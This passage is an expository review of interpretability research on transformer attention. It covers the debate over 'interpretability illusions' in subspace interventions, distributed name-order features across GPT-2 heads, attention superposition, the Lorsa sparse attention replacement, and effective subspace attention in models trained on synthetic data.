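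Swaps in the residual stream are also safer because all earlier outputs at a token pass through it, whereas an MLP sits beside it. A signal traveling from one head to another also enters the MLPs between them, and their neurons respond to it even if their outputs contribute nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect illusory directions in most MLPs between two communicating heads. Two such MLPs lie between heads 7.9 and 9.9. The researchers recommend searching in the stream and checking any direction by more than its effect on the output.

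### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The group, which includes some developers of distributed alignment search, regards these directions as reflecting how networks represent information. Their main technical objection is that the null-space test can reject a direction that everyone agrees is real.

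Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper as their example. An input x produces the hidden vector (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, which is x. The third coordinate carries the signal, but because the output weights are (0, 2, 1), its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). If the input is 1, swapping in the activation for 5 along (0, 0, 1) changes the output to 5. With the row-space part alone, Wu and colleagues get only 1.8.

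That number depends on using the row-space part at its reduced length. A subspace swap uses unit vectors, and if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would widen the gap, but it closes it. The test still fails in this network because the output is a single number, so the network reads along one line and the test can't distinguish any two directions. The row-space part of the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, rescales to the same unit vector as (0, 0.4, 0.2) and also gives 5. An MLP that writes to 768 dimensions doesn't have this problem.

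The broader objection is correct. Activations vary along many directions that the next matrix ignores, so the direction of a real feature will usually have a null-space part, and this is not a defect. It matters whether the part that later components read also varies between prompts when nobody intervenes. In the MLP of layer 8, that part varies much less than the null-space part.

Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the effect by the fractional decrease in logit difference. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, the fractional decrease is about 50% although the prediction hasn't changed. They read an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure in the MLP. But the model is much more confident on this task than in their example. Removing 46.7% of a logit difference of 3.5 lowers the odds from 33:1 to about 6.5:1.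 Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component in a circuit where several contribute to the same signal, since three such components together would reverse the answer. A small change in the prediction also wouldn't settle whether the model normally uses the path behind it.

The objection to a second experiment is stronger. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and these also stopped working without their null-space part. They trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only needs to learn to return one answer, and shouldn't be expected to reveal anything about how the model recalls facts.

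The swap in the two-coordinate example can also be described as revealing a real variable whose effect another variable normally hides. The directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both carry the name, and b is the amount along the first minus the amount along the second, with the difference divided by √2. The two contributions normally cancel, and a swap along one direction breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically possible and that they have no definition of the true explanation of a network. They consider the description unlikely to hold for most MLPs, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain strong features that cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights supports their view.

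### Checking the inhibition directions

Merullo and colleagues knew of this argument when they intervened on the inhibition heads. As a check, they swapped the subspaces of the inhibition channel between prompts with opposite name orders, which gave a fractional logit difference decrease of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%. A baseline gave −8% and 0%, and a vector optimized for the task gave 111.5% and 45.1%. Based on this evidence, they consider the one-dimensional subspaces a primary mechanism for choosing the name.

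The comparison figures match the rows in the table above for the whole MLP activation and the gradient direction in the residual stream. The baseline therefore shows that the layer-8 MLP has little effect, and is not a control for swapping an arbitrary part of the inhibition heads' output. The gradient direction is a better comparison. It acts on the sum of all earlier outputs, and the inhibition directions have most of its effect while changing only what a few heads write.

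The illusion is itself a large effect with the wrong cause, however, so a large effect can't rule it out. The way Merullo and colleagues chose the directions is a better argument against it. Each is the output direction of one rank-one piece of a head's OV matrix. This direction is a fixed vector, so when the piece writes more, the part that head 9.9 reads and the part that it ignores grow together. In the illusion, only the ignored part varies. A head's 64 output directions are perpendicular, so the amount of the head's output along one of them comes from that piece alone, apart from biases. If that amount differs between the two name orders in normal runs, as the separation of prompts along these directions indicates, then the signal that reaches head 9.9 differs too.

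### One feature in several heads

Even a direction that the model does use may not belong to any single head. Wu and colleagues looked for name order in GPT-2 small by training a direction at each of several points along the path to the final "to". Interchange accuracy rose from about 11% in the stream before layer 8 to about 69% after it. Layer 8's attention output alone reached about 48%, while the MLPs' inputs and outputs stayed at 0%.

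They then trained a direction on each of the layer's 12 heads separately, and every one scored 0%. Leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10 from the combined heads caused the largest drops, as expected from the known circuit, but these two heads together scored less than 20%. At layer 9, they looked for the name that the heads copy. Removing name mover 9.9 caused the largest drop, yet it too scored 0% alone, and it took up to 11 heads to get close to the best result.

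Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads process this information in a very distributed way. But their measure counts only changed predictions, which may make the heads look more dependent on one another than they are. A head that lowered the odds for the right name from 33:1 to 2:1 on every prompt would still score 0%. The fractional measure would have been more informative here. It would also help explain why a multiple of one vector in head 8.10 can redirect head 9.9 in the experiments by Merullo and colleagues, who chose the vector's size instead of taking it from another prompt.

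Studying one head can also mislead when several heads share a feature. Suppose that, after attending to a certain token, one head writes f + g and another writes f − g. Their outputs sum to 2f, so later layers receive only f from the pair. Someone who studied the first head alone would conclude that it moves both f and g.

The idea that this is common is called attention superposition. Its proponents suppose that an attention layer consists of many simple units, each of which moves a particular kind of information between particular kinds of tokens. A unit can be spread over several heads, and a head can contain parts of several units. A layer may then have more units than heads, just as it can store more features than it has dimensions.

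*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects the evidence that a single head can be the wrong unit. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also handle acronyms, copy tokens and compare numbers. One attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads failed for more than 90% of them. Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs find features that several heads contribute to. Jermyn and colleagues also built a small example in which two heads hold five units. This example proves that superposition is possible, but the failure to interpret GPT-2's heads could have other causes, such as too narrow a choice of texts.

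### Replacing heads by narrower units

To find the units, He and colleagues train a replacement for each attention layer, called low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa. It receives the same input as the original layer and learns to predict the same output. Each of its units has an attention pattern A_ij, but only one value per token and one output direction:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_V · x_j), and the unit writes z_i w_O.

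Here the unit reads along a single vector, w_V, and writes along a single vector, w_O. At each token, only the units with the largest z contribute, and the rest are set to zero. Splitting z_i into one term per source token shows where a unit gets its information.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
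| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |
| Value and output dimensions per unit | 1 | 1 |
| Query and key dimensions | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |

The units are one-dimensional only in the information they move. Although He and colleagues wanted one-dimensional queries and keys too, performance dropped significantly as they reduced those dimensions, especially below the size in the original heads. They take this as a sign that even a simple unit may need several dimensions to choose where to attend. An induction unit, for example, might have to recognize many different previous tokens.

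To limit the number of parameters, Lorsa shares each set of query and key weights among 64 units in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Such a group is almost an ordinary head, except that only a few of its value dimensions can be active at once. In effect, Lorsa replaces a layer with one that has eight times as many heads, with most of the output switched off at any given token.

About a quarter of the learned units correspond to several original heads. One of them, in layer 5 of Pythia-160M, predicts "you" when the text repeats an earlier phrase containing that word. This function is split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, so the unit does something narrower than either head. Other units match known types of head, including name movers and heads that attend to the first token.

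In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found units for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and one to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three further units do the same for 62.

They also tested how well a language model could explain Lorsa's units in Pythia, compared with the features of sparse autoencoders of the same size. In 24 comparisons across layers, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. So the units are about as easy to interpret as the features, with the advantage that each unit has its own attention pattern or shares one with a known group.

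These results don't show that the original layer is made of such units. Training forces the replacement to use one-dimensional outputs and few active units, so it will find a description of that kind whether or not it is the natural one. Wang and colleagues, who measured the rank of attention outputs, say that the practical success of sparse methods isn't a direct test of superposition.

Lorsa also has practical problems. Most units never become active, though the starting directions that Wang and colleagues chose for autoencoders help reduce the number here too. Each replacement covers one layer, so it misses units that span several. In early attempts, He and colleagues failed to find units that affect the queries or keys of later units. This is a serious gap because such connections are the best-established examples of communication between whole heads.

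### Separate subspaces, shared heads

When a head in a language model is hard to interpret, it's hard to tell whether it serves several functions, does part of one, or only seems that way because researchers chose the wrong description. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, an ICML 2026 paper, avoids this problem by studying transformers trained on artificial sequences. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence. The model has to keep a separate prediction for each factor, and theory specifies how each prediction should change with every new token.

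In the study, the trained models represent the factors in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream, but each subspace need not have its own head or group of heads. Some heads specialize in one factor, some have to combine with others to update one factor, and some contribute to several. The arrangement depends on the spectrum of the data-generating process, the number of heads and the course of training.

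The task constrains only the sum of what the heads write. Suppose that, at one destination, the update of factor F should take 60% of its information from token 1 and 40% from token 2, while the update of factor G should take 20% from token 1 and 80% from token 2. Two heads can produce these updates in at least two ways.

| | Attention to tokens 1 and 2 | Strength on F | Strength on G |
|---|---|---|---|
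| **Specialized:** head 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Specialized:** head 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Shared:** head 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Shared:** head 2 | 0, 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The strength is the factor by which a head's OV matrix multiplies information in that subspace. With shared heads, F receives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6 from token 1 and 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 from token 2, as it should, and G receives 0.2 and 0.8. Later layers can't tell the two arrangements apart. The same shared heads can also serve destinations that need other proportions, as long as this doesn't require negative attention weights. (A softmax can only approach weights of exactly 0 and 1.)

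Looking at attention patterns alone, one would find the right proportions in the specialized heads and nowhere in the shared ones. The study therefore introduces effective subspace attention, a number that combines the attention patterns with the way the OV matrices route information. In this example, the natural version for factor F is

Σ_h A^h_ij c^h_F,

where c^h_F is head h's strength on F. It gives 0.6 and 0.4 for both arrangements. According to the study, the quantity recovers the contribution to each subspace even when the individual attention patterns are illegible.

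Computing such a quantity requires knowing the subspaces. In the artificial task they follow from the process that generated the data, but in a language model researchers have to find them first, with methods that can pick out the wrong directions. A sum over all the heads in a layer can also hide differences that matter for an intervention. Deleting head 1 in the specialized arrangement leaves F with nothing and G unaffected, but in the shared arrangement both factors lose everything they were getting from token 1.
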